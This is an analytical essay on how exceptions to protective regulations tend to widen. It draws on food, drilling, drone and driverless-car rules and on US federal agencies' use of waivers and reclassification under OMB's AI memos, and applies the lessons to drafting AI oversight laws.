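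The GRAS system has a similar exemption, since a company can rely on a substance's common use in food before 1958. The 2026 proposal would add a milder one. According to Beveridge & Diamond, companies already selling substances that they themselves judged to be GRAS could temporarily report them in a simpler way, without sending the safety data at first. That may be sensible, because the FDA would otherwise receive many full notices at once, but the agency would also see the least evidence about products people are already eating.

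An oversight law that exempted payment agents already in use would give companies a reason to keep the oldest ones, which are likely to make more mistakes and have worse logs than their replacements. Applying the law to existing agents after a few months' delay would give companies time to adapt without this incentive.

An exemption can also become more harmful without being widened, because circumstances change. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted ship discharges from its water-pollution permit requirements. An official later explained that the agency hadn't thought the matter important at the time. Ships then brought zebra mussels and other foreign species into the Great Lakes in their ballast water, and the mussels still do millions of dollars of damage a year, much of it by clogging pipes. An exemption that allows payments of up to $1,000 without approval could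 become more harmful in the same way if fraudsters began using AI to send thousands of convincing invoices for $900.

### When special permission becomes routine

Drilling rigs use a blowout preventer, a large set of valves on the wellhead, to seal a well that is out of control. US regulations required regular tests of this equipment, but the agency in charge could grant exemptions. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Coglianese and colleagues quote the chief counsel to the national commission on the disaster, who found that it had by then "become routine" for officials to grant certain exemptions, mostly from these tests, to suit deepwater operations. The agency had approved some for this well only days before the explosion. Coglianese and colleagues say that exemptions "appear to have contributed" to the accident.

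The wells were a growing part of the industry, and nothing in this account suggests that they were emergencies. The testing rules apparently suited them badly. Officials could have written new rules for deep water, but it is much quicker to approve one more exemption than to change a regulation. The waivers made the rule tolerable for everyone who would have complained, rather than prompting somebody to ask whether it was wrong. The government reformed the system after the disaster, but by early 2019 officials had reportedly issued nearly 1,700 waivers from the new safety requirements.

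American agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and let the public comment on it, but they may skip this step for "good cause", for example when a delay would be dangerous. Connor Raso found that they exempted about half of all rules from the comment process between 1995 and 2012. That half includes some kinds of rule that the law exempts outright, and many of the exempted rules were probably minor. The finding still suggests that agencies will often use an exception as loose as "good cause" if they decide for themselves whether it applies.

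Officials can also use an emergency clause when there is no sign of an emergency. In 2019 the US State Department used one to skip the usual waiting period, during which Congress could have blocked a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Coglianese and colleagues note that nobody showed there was an emergency. The narrow emergency clause suggested earlier for hospitals would be harder to misuse because it depends on facts that an inspector can check.

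### Who asks for exceptions

Political scientists have long had an explanation for why exceptions tend to multiply. In the 1960s Mancur Olson argued that large groups are hard to organise when each member has only a little at stake, because everyone hopes somebody else will do the work. James Q. Wilson later applied similar reasoning to regulation, arguing that when a policy gives large benefits to a few companies and spreads the burden thinly over everyone else, the companies will lobby for it and hardly anyone will lobby against it. An exception from a protective rule usually distributes benefits and burdens in this way.

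Suppose a vendor asks for an exception that covers a million of its customers' payments a month. Each approval costs $2, so the customers would save $2 million a month, and the vendor could charge them for some of it. Without approvals, another 2,500 payments of $1,000 each would go to fraudsters every month. That $2.5 million loss is more than the saving, but if it is spread across 100,000 suppliers, each loses an average of $25 a month. The vendor can easily afford a lobbyist, while most of the suppliers will never hear of the proposal.

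Coglianese and colleagues give the example of an American rule that requires oil refineries to use renewable fuel or buy credits from those that do. The EPA can grant a waiver to a small refinery that would suffer disproportionate hardship. In 2018, it granted one to a large refinery owned by the investor Carl Icahn, who had advised President Trump on regulation until August 2017. His company's share price more than doubled between that month and May 2018, shortly after news of the waiver came out, though other things may have contributed. Few members of the public would have noticed any loss from the waiver. The public and the company's competitors learned about it only because somebody told the press.

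Some of the evidence doesn't fit the theory that lobbying explains most exceptions. Regulations on farming and mining, where the theory would predict many exceptions, have relatively few words that lift obligations. Tax regulations have the most, about one for every three that impose them. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that established companies may welcome regulation if it keeps out competitors. Another possible explanation is that a farm lobby needs only one well-placed exemption, which would barely change the word counts.

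Regulators also benefit from exceptions. In *Government by Waiver*, published in National Affairs, the legal scholar Richard Epstein argues that the power to excuse companies from rules makes them dependent on officials' goodwill, and so less willing to stand up to them. A regulator can also offer a waiver in return for concessions that it couldn't lawfully demand. That gives the regulator a reason to keep a burdensome rule and grant waivers from it, even when correcting the rule for everyone would be fairer.

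Sometimes a government uses exceptions to undo a law it can't repeal. Shortly after taking office in 2017, President Trump ordered agencies to waive, delay or grant exemptions from parts of the health insurance law that he wanted Congress to repeal. The Obama administration had earlier declined to enforce federal cannabis law in states that had legalised the drug. Governments make decisions like these openly and all at once, not through gradual creep. A drafter can't prevent them entirely, but can make them harder by stating the grounds for an exception in the statute and leaving officials less room to add their own.

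### Why exceptions are easier to grant than rules are to make

Under American law, officials face much closer checks when they impose an obligation than when they lift one. Coglianese and colleagues trace this to 1946, when Congress passed the main statute on agency procedure. Its conservative supporters wanted to protect businesses from New Deal agencies, and few people then worried that agencies would be too generous.

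An agency must usually ask for public comments again before adding a new duty to a regulation it has already proposed, but it can almost always drop a duty without doing so. White House economists review regulations that would cost companies $100 million a year or more, but former members of that office told researchers that an exemption saving companies the same amount wouldn't trigger a review. Waivers for individual applicants have almost no general procedure.

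Exceptions are also hard to find. Coglianese and colleagues took two random samples of 75 provisions that let agencies grant waivers, one from statutes and one from regulations, and looked for public information about them.

| What they looked for | Statutes | Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement to disclose anything about the waivers | 15% | 20% |
| Any information online | 39% | 47% |
| A list of who had received one | 20% | 16% |

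Publication requirements alone might not solve this. An agency usually can't enforce a regulation it hasn't published, so it has a strong reason to publish it. But an unpublished waiver still works, because the agency only has to leave the company alone. An AI law could change this by making a waiver protect a company only from the day it appears on a public register. The company would then make sure that the regulator published it. The law would also have to let somebody other than the regulator enforce the default, because otherwise the regulator could still excuse a company by quietly not enforcing the default.

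Courts offer less protection against bad exceptions than against bad rules. A company that has to obey a new rule can nearly always challenge it, but someone harmed by an exemption has to show a specific injury of their own, which is difficult when the harm is small or widely spread. Courts also generally won't review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule in a particular case.

In 1980, the Supreme Court overturned a tighter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the federal workplace safety agency had not shown a significant risk at the old limit. The new limit applied to refineries and similar plants but left out petrol stations, where about 800,000 people worked. The court called this omission "particularly significant" but did nothing about it, since nobody in the case had objected. Petrol station workers probably had no union that could have paid for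 a lawsuit.

Because of this imbalance, an AI statute in the United States can't rely on general administrative law to control its exceptions and has to specify who may challenge them. For the invoice law, that could include any supplier who lost money through an unapproved payment. Other countries have different procedures, so drafters there should check whether the same imbalance exists.

### How general exception creep is

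The cases above don't establish that exceptions usually grow. Journalists and scholars tend to write about an exemption when it leads to a disaster or benefits someone very rich, and rarely when companies have used it properly for decades. Coglianese and colleagues say they chose their examples to illustrate risks. A fair test would take a random sample of exceptions from, say, 1990 and track what happened to each. The closest evidence in their study is the flat ratio in the Code of Federal Regulations, which is evidence against a general tendency for exceptions to grow, at least in the wording of regulations.

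Counting how often people use an exception can also mislead. If the number of invoices doubles, the number of exempt payments will probably double too, even if the exception hasn't expanded. The share of covered cases that use the exception is a better measure, but a regulator can calculate it only if it knows the total number of cases, which the FDA doesn't know for food ingredients.

Some exceptions have grown because of what regulators have learned. The pension agency freed 94% of plans from reports so it could focus on those most likely to fail, which seems a good use of its time. In 2018, 73% of the new drugs that the FDA approved had gone through a programme that skips or shortens major steps. A critic could object that the exception now covers most approvals, but a patient with no other treatment might call that progress. The figure alone isn't enough to tell who is right, and it would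 help to know whether the shortened reviews missed problems that full ones would have caught.

An exception should grow only after evidence about the exempt cases has come in. If a payment regulator raises the ceiling from $1,000 to $2,000 because two years of audits found hardly any losses below $1,000 and few just above it, the list is working as it should. If it raises the ceiling because applications are piling up, it is widening the exception to reduce its workload, as the FDA did in 1997.

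While negotiating the EU's AI Act, legislators gave companies more ways out of the high-risk category but shortened the list of offences for which police may use live facial recognition. This may be because the high-risk duties cost many companies money, while the facial recognition rules mainly restrict the police, whose use of the technology had determined opponents in Parliament.

Flexible standards can erode too, but less visibly. Under a duty of "appropriate oversight", a clerk might spend three minutes on each invoice in the first year and 14 seconds in the fifth. No legislature or regulator would have approved the change, so there would be no recorded exception to count. People can count the exemptions in American overtime law because Congress had to write each one down. Lists may therefore seem more likely to erode than standards partly because their growth leaves a record.

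A precise rule can weaken even without a new exception if companies control the measurements. American coal mines have to limit the dust that miners breathe. Under the old rules, inspectors relied on samples that covered only eight hours, even when shifts were longer. Mines could also apparently take some samples on days when low production kept dust down. Fake invoices used to test reviewers would have the same weakness if a company could insert them on a quiet day.

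### Exceptions that stayed narrow or became narrower

Regulators sometimes tighten exceptions. In 2014 the mine safety agency required mines to take dust samples over whole shifts and at no less than 80% of normal production, though it still set no separate limit for silica, a particularly harmful dust. California's medical exemptions from school vaccination also fell sharply after the state began reviewing them. In both cases the people who wanted the exception lost some control over the evidence for it.

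Clear statutory wording can also limit exceptions. The EPA once tried to exempt small sources of greenhouse gases from a permit requirement because there were too many of them to handle. The Supreme Court rejected the exemption in 2014 because it contradicted the text of the Clean Air Act. A statute with firm numbers stops an agency from adding its own exceptions, including sensible ones, so the legislature has to correct any mistakes itself.

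The US communications regulator is a more surprising example, because an open-ended power to waive its own rules seems likely to produce more and more exceptions. But it lists waiver requests in a public database, takes comments on them and publishes its decisions, although the law doesn't require this. Coglianese and colleagues think these records may be one reason why courts seem to review its waivers more often than those of other agencies. They don't measure whether the regulator grants fewer waivers as a result. A competitor who thinks a waiver is unfair can still find out that it exists, read the reasons and sue, which the refinery's rivals could not do until someone leaked the news.

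## What happened under the US government's rules for its own AI

Since 2024 the US government has applied something close to a strict default with listed exceptions to its own AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, requires safeguards for important uses of AI, allows a few exceptions and makes agencies publish what they do. This is the fullest test so far of this design for AI. It is an imperfect guide to a law for companies, because the official who grants an exception usually works for the agency that wants it, and the rules give the public no enforceable rights.

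### The 2025 rules step by step

The current rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21. An agency first has to decide whether a use of AI is "high-impact". A use qualifies if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, access to housing or credit, or health. This applies whether or not a person oversees the use, so an agency can't avoid the label just by adding a reviewer, whereas a company might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR that way.

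But officials still have to judge what counts as a principal basis. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag 1,000 of its 50,000 claims as possible fraud. Investigators look into them and stop payment on 300. The office can say it relied on the investigators' findings and not the model. Yet most of those 300 claimants would probably still be receiving their benefits if the model hadn't flagged them.

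To reduce such arguments, the memo lists fifteen categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, traffic control, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption if "an appropriate agency official" states in writing that the use doesn't meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision.

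For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
- write an impact assessment, which a colleague who didn't help develop the system reviews and a named official signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
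- let users and the public give feedback.

Several of these duties, including the one on human oversight, are flexible standards. OMB sensibly allowed some flexibility, because an automatic safety device may have to act at once to prevent an injury, and waiting for a person's approval would defeat its purpose.

The memo allows two main exceptions. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them, but the memo doesn't define either limit. The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system, after a written risk assessment finds that the safeguard would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish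 a summary of each waiver, and of each determination that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, with its reasons.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. After that, they had to stop any high-impact use that didn't comply. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and its safeguards don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

### What OMB changed from the 2024 version

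The 2025 memo replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. The new memo has a similar structure but makes it easier in some respects to depart from the default.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a covered use | The AI is a principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety, or directly produces an action affecting safety | The AI is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect |
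| OMB presumes coverage in a listed field when | The AI controls or "significantly influence[s]" the outcome | The AI is a principal basis for the outcome |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Only the chief AI officer | An appropriate agency official |
| Evidence needed to rebut it | A risk assessment of the particular system and its context | Written documentation |
| Report to OMB on the rebuttal | Within 30 days | On request |
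| Waiver of a safeguard | Chief AI officer, with a risk assessment and a report within 30 days | The same |
| Extra time | Extensions of up to a year | A new deadline for everyone |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt on conditions |

Some accounts treat "principal basis" as an invention of the 2025 memo, but both definitions contain it. The more important change is to the presumption. Under the 2024 memo, the benefits office's fraud model would have been presumptively covered because it significantly influenced who lost their benefits, and the chief AI officer would have needed a risk assessment to show otherwise. Under the 2025 wording, an official who thinks the model isn't a principal basis might conclude that the presumption never applied, and so write nothing. (Another passage asks for written documentation for any use in the listed categories, so the memo isn't clear on this.)

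The 2025 test for waivers has the same wording as the 2024 test, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes it as more permissive. What OMB did change was reclassification, making it easier for agencies to reclassify a presumed use. In 2024, reclassification had to go through the same official as a waiver and required the same kind of risk assessment and the same report. In 2025, OMB kept those requirements for waivers but dropped most of them for reclassification.

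OMB added some of the checks on waivers because the public asked for them. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to comments on the draft, acknowledges fears that chief AI officers would have too much discretion. Some commenters wanted time limits on waivers or no waivers at all. OMB chose annual certification and public summaries instead. It also rejected an exhaustive list of covered uses, arguing that the technology changes quickly and that the risk of a use depends heavily on its context. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a general definition alongside the list, but somebody then has to interpret the definition in each case.

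### The extensions of 2024

The 2024 memo gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to comply. An agency could ask OMB for up to one more year for a use that couldn't feasibly meet the deadline. The agency had to explain in detail why it couldn't comply, how it was limiting the risks in the meantime and how it would meet every requirement.

Most agencies with covered uses seem to have needed more time. Burgan's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that 206 of the 227 uses then listed as affecting rights or safety received extensions. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, reducing emerging risks and impact assessments. The evaluations and assessments are among the main ways to find out whether a system is safe.

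OMB had ruled out a second extension. But in April 2025, eight months before the last extensions would have run out, it replaced the whole memo and set a new deadline a year away. A use that missed the original deadline could therefore have had sixteen more months to comply. This may have been fair to agencies adjusting to new rules, but it meant the limit on extensions was never tested.

### What agencies reported

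Agencies must also list their uses of AI every year. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the 2025 list from OMB's data file, counts 3,611 uses. Agencies designated 445 of these as high-impact and labelled another 110 "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact". If all 445 also fell into a presumed category, agencies rebutted the presumption for about one in five presumed uses. The share would be higher if some of the 445 were outside those categories. Neither figure includes uses that an agency never recognised as presumed high-impact.

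The share of AI uses listed as high-impact varies widely between agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 215 of its 367 uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 2 of 447. HHS does less direct patient care, which could explain much of the gap. But 89 of the HHS uses support health and medical services, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), so 2 still looks low.

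High-impact uses rose from 351 in 2024 to 445 in 2025, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Part of that fall comes from a change in NASA's reporting rather than from the new definition. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, so the reporting change accounts for more than a third of the fall.

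Published figures for the inventory's growth also differ. Brookings gives 41 agencies and 69% growth, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 56 agencies and 105% growth. Both use the same 2025 total, but GovExec compares it with an early 2024 count of 1,757, while Brookings' percentages imply a later count of about 2,130. The 56 may include agencies that replied without listing any individual uses, since OMB's data file has entries from 41.

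The safeguards are harder to assess. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics found that 318 of the 445 high-impact uses (71%) had no answer on pre-deployment testing, and only 16 had an established appeal process. The count of blanks overstates how many required answers are missing, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires these answers only for fully deployed uses. An agency that left the testing answer blank may still have tested the system, but nobody outside the agency can tell.

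### What agencies did at the deadline

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of these, 175 were designated high-impact (or the 2024 equivalent) in both years, and 32 lost the designation. For more than half of the 32, agencies gave the reason that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the designation, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

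Agencies kept the designation for about 85% of the 207 designated uses that Brookings could follow from the 2024 inventory, which is evidence against agencies having dropped it en masse to avoid the rules. But that inventory contained 351 designated uses. Agencies may have retired, renamed or reclassified the other 144, and an outsider can't easily tell which without consistent identification numbers.

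Further changes came around the April deadline. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and checked their updated inventories:

- The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from its two deployed high-impact uses. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one laboratory.
- The Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. Its one deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.
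- Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back into development, and filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed ones.
- The State Department retired one use that had been a pilot.
- NASA kept its one high-impact use, although nobody had finished the independent review.
- Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no updated inventory.

FedScoop found hardly any waivers. It describes one, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, where the Department of Energy waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need a waiver.

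The known ways out can be compared by what an agency had to do to use them:

| Way out | What it required | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Extension (2024 memo) | A detailed justification, a plan and OMB's approval | 206 of 227 uses |
| Determination that a presumed use isn't high-impact | Written documentation from an agency official | 110 uses |
| Waiver | A risk assessment, the chief AI officer's decision, a report to OMB and yearly certification | Almost none |
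| Pilot exemption | Certification by the chief AI officer | Unknown; the inventory lists 440 pilots at all levels of risk |
| Retirement or a return to development | Giving up the use, at least for now | Five uses around the deadline |

The last row is a success for the rule, or at least not a failure, because an agency that can't show a system is safe enough should stop using it. A few agencies did, but the inventory doesn't give their reasons, and some of those projects might have ended anyway.

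### Why agencies used so few waivers

Agencies seem to have chosen the easier way to avoid the safeguards. For a waiver, a senior official must state, in a document OMB will see, that the agency is going without a safeguard. For a determination, a less senior official only has to write that the safeguards don't apply, and the agency no longer has to report on them in the inventory. A trigger can therefore work as an unlisted exception, and agencies used it far more often than the waiver, which was the listed one.

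The effort of justifying a waiver can't be the whole explanation, though, because extensions also required a detailed justification and agencies obtained 206 of them. Perhaps officials find it easier to admit they need more time than to argue that a safeguard would do harm. They also have to defend a waiver again every year, whereas an extension ends on its own.

A more charitable explanation is that the agencies were correcting honest mistakes. A general office assistant such as Copilot probably never belonged on the high-impact list, and records management software may not have either. The eight uses that agencies added to the list also suggest that some officials were trying to apply the definition properly. The nine law enforcement uses that the Department of Justice downgraded are less reassuring. Some of them help FBI field offices sort threats. An agent may make the final decision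 about each threat, but the sorting can determine which ones an agent looks at first.

Critics think the definition makes such results more likely. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called it "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That is a better test for an inspector, but it would also cover a program that merely translates or formats the file an official reads. OMB would then need exceptions for such tools, but those exceptions would at least be visible.

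Late paperwork explains some of the gaps. The government had shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, and Homeland Security was in a second, partial shutdown when the deadline passed. Brookings published its analysis only twelve days after the deadline. But the 2024 memo had required similar safeguards, so agencies had been preparing for about two years. Poor records are also an old problem. GAO, Congress's audit office, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 early inventories. Delay explains blank fields better than it explains reclassification, because changing a label takes a decision.

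All of these data come from the agencies themselves, so some waivers may be unpublished. Langevin's review of four agencies' compliance plans lists existing waivers at Homeland Security and the General Services Administration as "undisclosed". In the other two plans, the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders said they expected no waivers. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Some agencies therefore seem to have planned from the start to do without them.

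Waivers may also be rare, however easy they are to get, if agencies face no penalty for breaking the rule without one. The Environmental Protection Agency and NASA each listed a high-impact use with unfinished safeguards after the deadline, and FedScoop reported no penalty for either. Some commenters on the 2024 draft suggested linking agencies' budgets to compliance, but OMB declined to commit to doing so.

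The available numbers can't show how much each explanation contributes. A count of the presumed uses that agencies reclassified under the stricter 2024 procedure would help, but on that year's inventory form, set out in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), agencies recorded only whether a use affected rights, safety, both or neither, so a reclassified use looked the same as one that was never in doubt. The 2025 inventory made reclassified uses easier to identify by giving them their own label, but that year's memo also made it easier for agencies to reclassify uses. A drafter could keep the label and restore the stronger evidence requirement.

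### Developments after the deadline

In August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, issued a memo to encourage the use of AI in federal hiring. The memo said that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). Yet OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes "pre-employment screening". The two are consistent if the AI is never a principal basis for rejecting anyone, but that depends on how recruiters use it. Such advice can influence every agency at once, while the determinations in the inventory concern individual uses.

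A count of zero high-impact uses deserves some suspicion too. The Small Business Administration had listed none by the April deadline. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general, its independent auditor, called for better classification of such uses.

Waivers may become more common at Homeland Security, which has 55 high-impact AI uses, including a facial recognition app that agents use on people they stop. The department's new AI policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including the prohibitions on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). OMB's conditions for waivers should still apply to the safeguards in its memo, but the officer alone can now lift prohibitions that exist only in the department's policy.

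Staff cuts are adding pressure on the default. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said they made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The department lists 4 of its 162 AI uses as high-impact. If it can't find enough reviewers for one of them, it can stop using the AI or seek a waiver by arguing that the oversight requirement impedes critical operations. It could also decide that the AI is no longer a principal basis for the decision, which would take less paperwork than a waiver and no extra staff.

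## Reviewing, expiring and updating exceptions

Waivers under the US government's rules for its own AI must be recertified every year, but agencies have granted so few that it is too early to tell whether this keeps them narrow. American regulators of trucks, drones and cars have granted temporary exceptions for much longer, so their experience is a better guide to what happens when an exception comes up for renewal and what a regulator should do when it keeps granting the same one.

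### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends an exception on a set date unless somebody renews it. This shifts the burden of persuading the legislature or the regulator to act from those who want to end the exception to those who want to keep it.

Having to renew an exception may not be much of an obstacle to keeping it. Congress created a tax credit for company research in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015. The companies that claimed the credit had good reason to lobby before each deadline. But a federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Since a deadlocked legislature can let a law lapse, a drafter should put expiry dates on the exceptions to an oversight law and not on the law itself.

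Truck safety regulation is a closer parallel to AI oversight. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration can exempt a driver or company from some of its rules for up to five years and then renew the exemption. It must first ask for public comments and find that safety would probably be as good as under the rule. In a March 2026 notice, it renewed 12 drivers' exemptions from a hearing standard for drivers for two more years, to match the length of their medical certificates.

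Those 12 renewals don't show how often exemptions end, because some drivers may not have applied again. Even a 100% renewal rate could be justified if each driver could show another two years of safe driving. A better test for renewal by habit is whether the regulator requires evidence that wasn't in the last application. For a payment agent, that evidence could be a new audit of a few hundred exempt payments.

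Short terms can also lead to careless renewals. The three officials in the earlier staffing example could decide 450 applications a year. If 1,200 companies hold exceptions, the officials need two years and eight months to review them all once, even if nobody new applies. With a one-year term, they would have to renew most of the exceptions without reading the evidence.

Under general administrative law in the United States, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a renewal application that arrived on time, and the law's definition of "license" includes statutory exemptions. A slow agency can therefore leave an exception in force for years after its expiry date. The statute could instead require approval for a random tenth of the company's exempt payments after the expiry date, and for all of them six months later. That would give the company a reason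 to apply early and to complain about delays.

### Public registers

Roadside inspectors need to know which trucks have exemptions. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance's list, *Relevant Active Exemptions*, gives the terms and end date of each one. One exemption covers a single route of less than 300 feet in Chattanooga, Tennessee, until April 2029. Another lets drivers for the steel company Cleveland-Cliffs work 16-hour shifts when they move scrap metal in two particular trucks. The entries are specific enough that an inspector who stops a different Cleveland-Cliffs truck can see that this exemption doesn't cover it.

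CVSA also keeps a list of expired exemptions, and an AI regulator should do the same. Each exception should keep its number when the regulator renews it. Otherwise, an exception renewed over ten years can look like five unrelated two-year ones.

### Drones and the move from waivers to a general rule

In 2012, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring drones into the national airspace. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the agency's approach since then as phased and incremental. The FAA's main rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, took effect in 2016. It requires drones to weigh less than 55 pounds, normally stay within 400 feet of the ground and remain in sight of their operators. The original version also banned flights at night and over bystanders.

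Part 107 lists which of these limits the FAA may waive. The list includes the height limit but not the weight limit. An operator who wants a waiver has to describe the flight and show that it can be safe. The FAA can waive the requirement to keep a drone in sight, but not for a company that carries other people's goods for pay, so delivery companies have had to go through airline certification instead.

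Most of the early waivers were for night flights, and the applicants proposed similar safeguards, mainly bright lights and extra training. After enough of these applications, the FAA knew what a good rule would require and could write the safeguards into it. Most operators have not needed a waiver since 2021, when the FAA began allowing trained operators to fly at night if the drone has a light that other pilots can see from three miles away.

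Drone flights beyond the operator's sight have been harder to regulate because they differ more from one another and the main danger is to people in other aircraft. The FAA ran a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020 and a second one that ended in 2025. According to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026), the second programme identified more challenges, and a third will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

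In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a general rule for these flights and 16 months from the proposal to finish it. The agency missed the first deadline, in September 2024, and published its proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026. The White House had been reviewing it since 10 July and was still doing so four days before the deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

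Because the second deadline ran from publication of the proposal, an 11-month delay in proposing the rule gave the FAA 11 more months to finish it. Setting both deadlines as calendar dates would have prevented this.

Part 107 requires drones to yield to all other aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would also sometimes require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to yield to a drone, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened comments on this in January 2026, and that Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions. A general rule can therefore impose duties on people who had no part in the waivers. A regulator that has heard mainly from applicants should consult those people before it assumes that a safe record under waivers is enough to justify the rule.

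An AI law could require the regulator to act on repeated waivers. For example, once the regulator has waived the same requirement on the same grounds 50 times, it would have 12 months to propose a general rule or stop granting the waiver. A duty like this might have forced officials to write proper testing rules for deepwater wells. An AI regulator could avoid the duty by describing each waiver slightly differently, so someone outside the regulator should count the waivers.

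The duty also needs a consequence if the regulator fails to meet it. In 1984 Congress set dates after which companies could not dispose of many untreated hazardous wastes on land, unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. The agency often missed ordinary deadlines but mostly met these, perhaps because industry badly wanted the standards. If payment waivers ended automatically after 12 months without a proposed rule, the companies that held them would press the regulator to propose one in time.

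### Driverless cars and the cap of 2,500

US vehicle standards are written for cars with human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt a car that doesn't comply, under a procedure called Part 555. NHTSA must publish the application, take comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest and meets one of four statutory grounds. One ground, economic hardship, is open only to companies that made no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year of production. Under the statute, *49 USC 30113*, an exemption on any other ground covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12 months and lasts up to two years, though NHTSA can renew it.

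Amazon's Zoox makes a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Zoox first certified that the vehicle met all federal safety standards and so needed no exemption. NHTSA began investigating that claim in 2022. It closed the investigation when it gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, InsideEVs reports, and in July 2026 it allowed commercial use. The commercial exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes and rear visibility, and runs until 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026).

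According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, the conditions include:

- trained remote assistants available at all times;
- no driving in bad weather, and no unaccompanied passengers under eight;
- monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations;
- notice of major software and hardware releases;
- a way to order the whole fleet to stop.

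The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year also limits the harm if NHTSA is wrong about the vehicle's safety. But it applies to each manufacturer separately, so ten exempt companies could sell 25,000 vehicles a year between them.

Carmakers have wanted a higher cap for years. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2017 would have raised it in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. The cap is set by statute, so NHTSA can't change it, and in 2025 the agency instead tried to make exemptions faster to get. NHTSA (2025) told manufacturers that applying fixed conditions to a changing technology had prolonged its reviews, and it promised more adaptable terms. It also opened its demonstration programme to American-built vehicles. From 2016 to 2024, it had exempted only imported vehicles under that programme, 347 of them for 295 projects.

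In February 2026 a House subcommittee considered two bills, one that would make "significant reforms" to the exemption process and another, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would allow cars without manual controls, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act advanced 12 to 11 after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports. In May another committee advanced a bill covering driverless trucks and buses, but Holland & Knight (2026) could not say whether Congress would agree on cars. The cap was still 2,500 when NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption.

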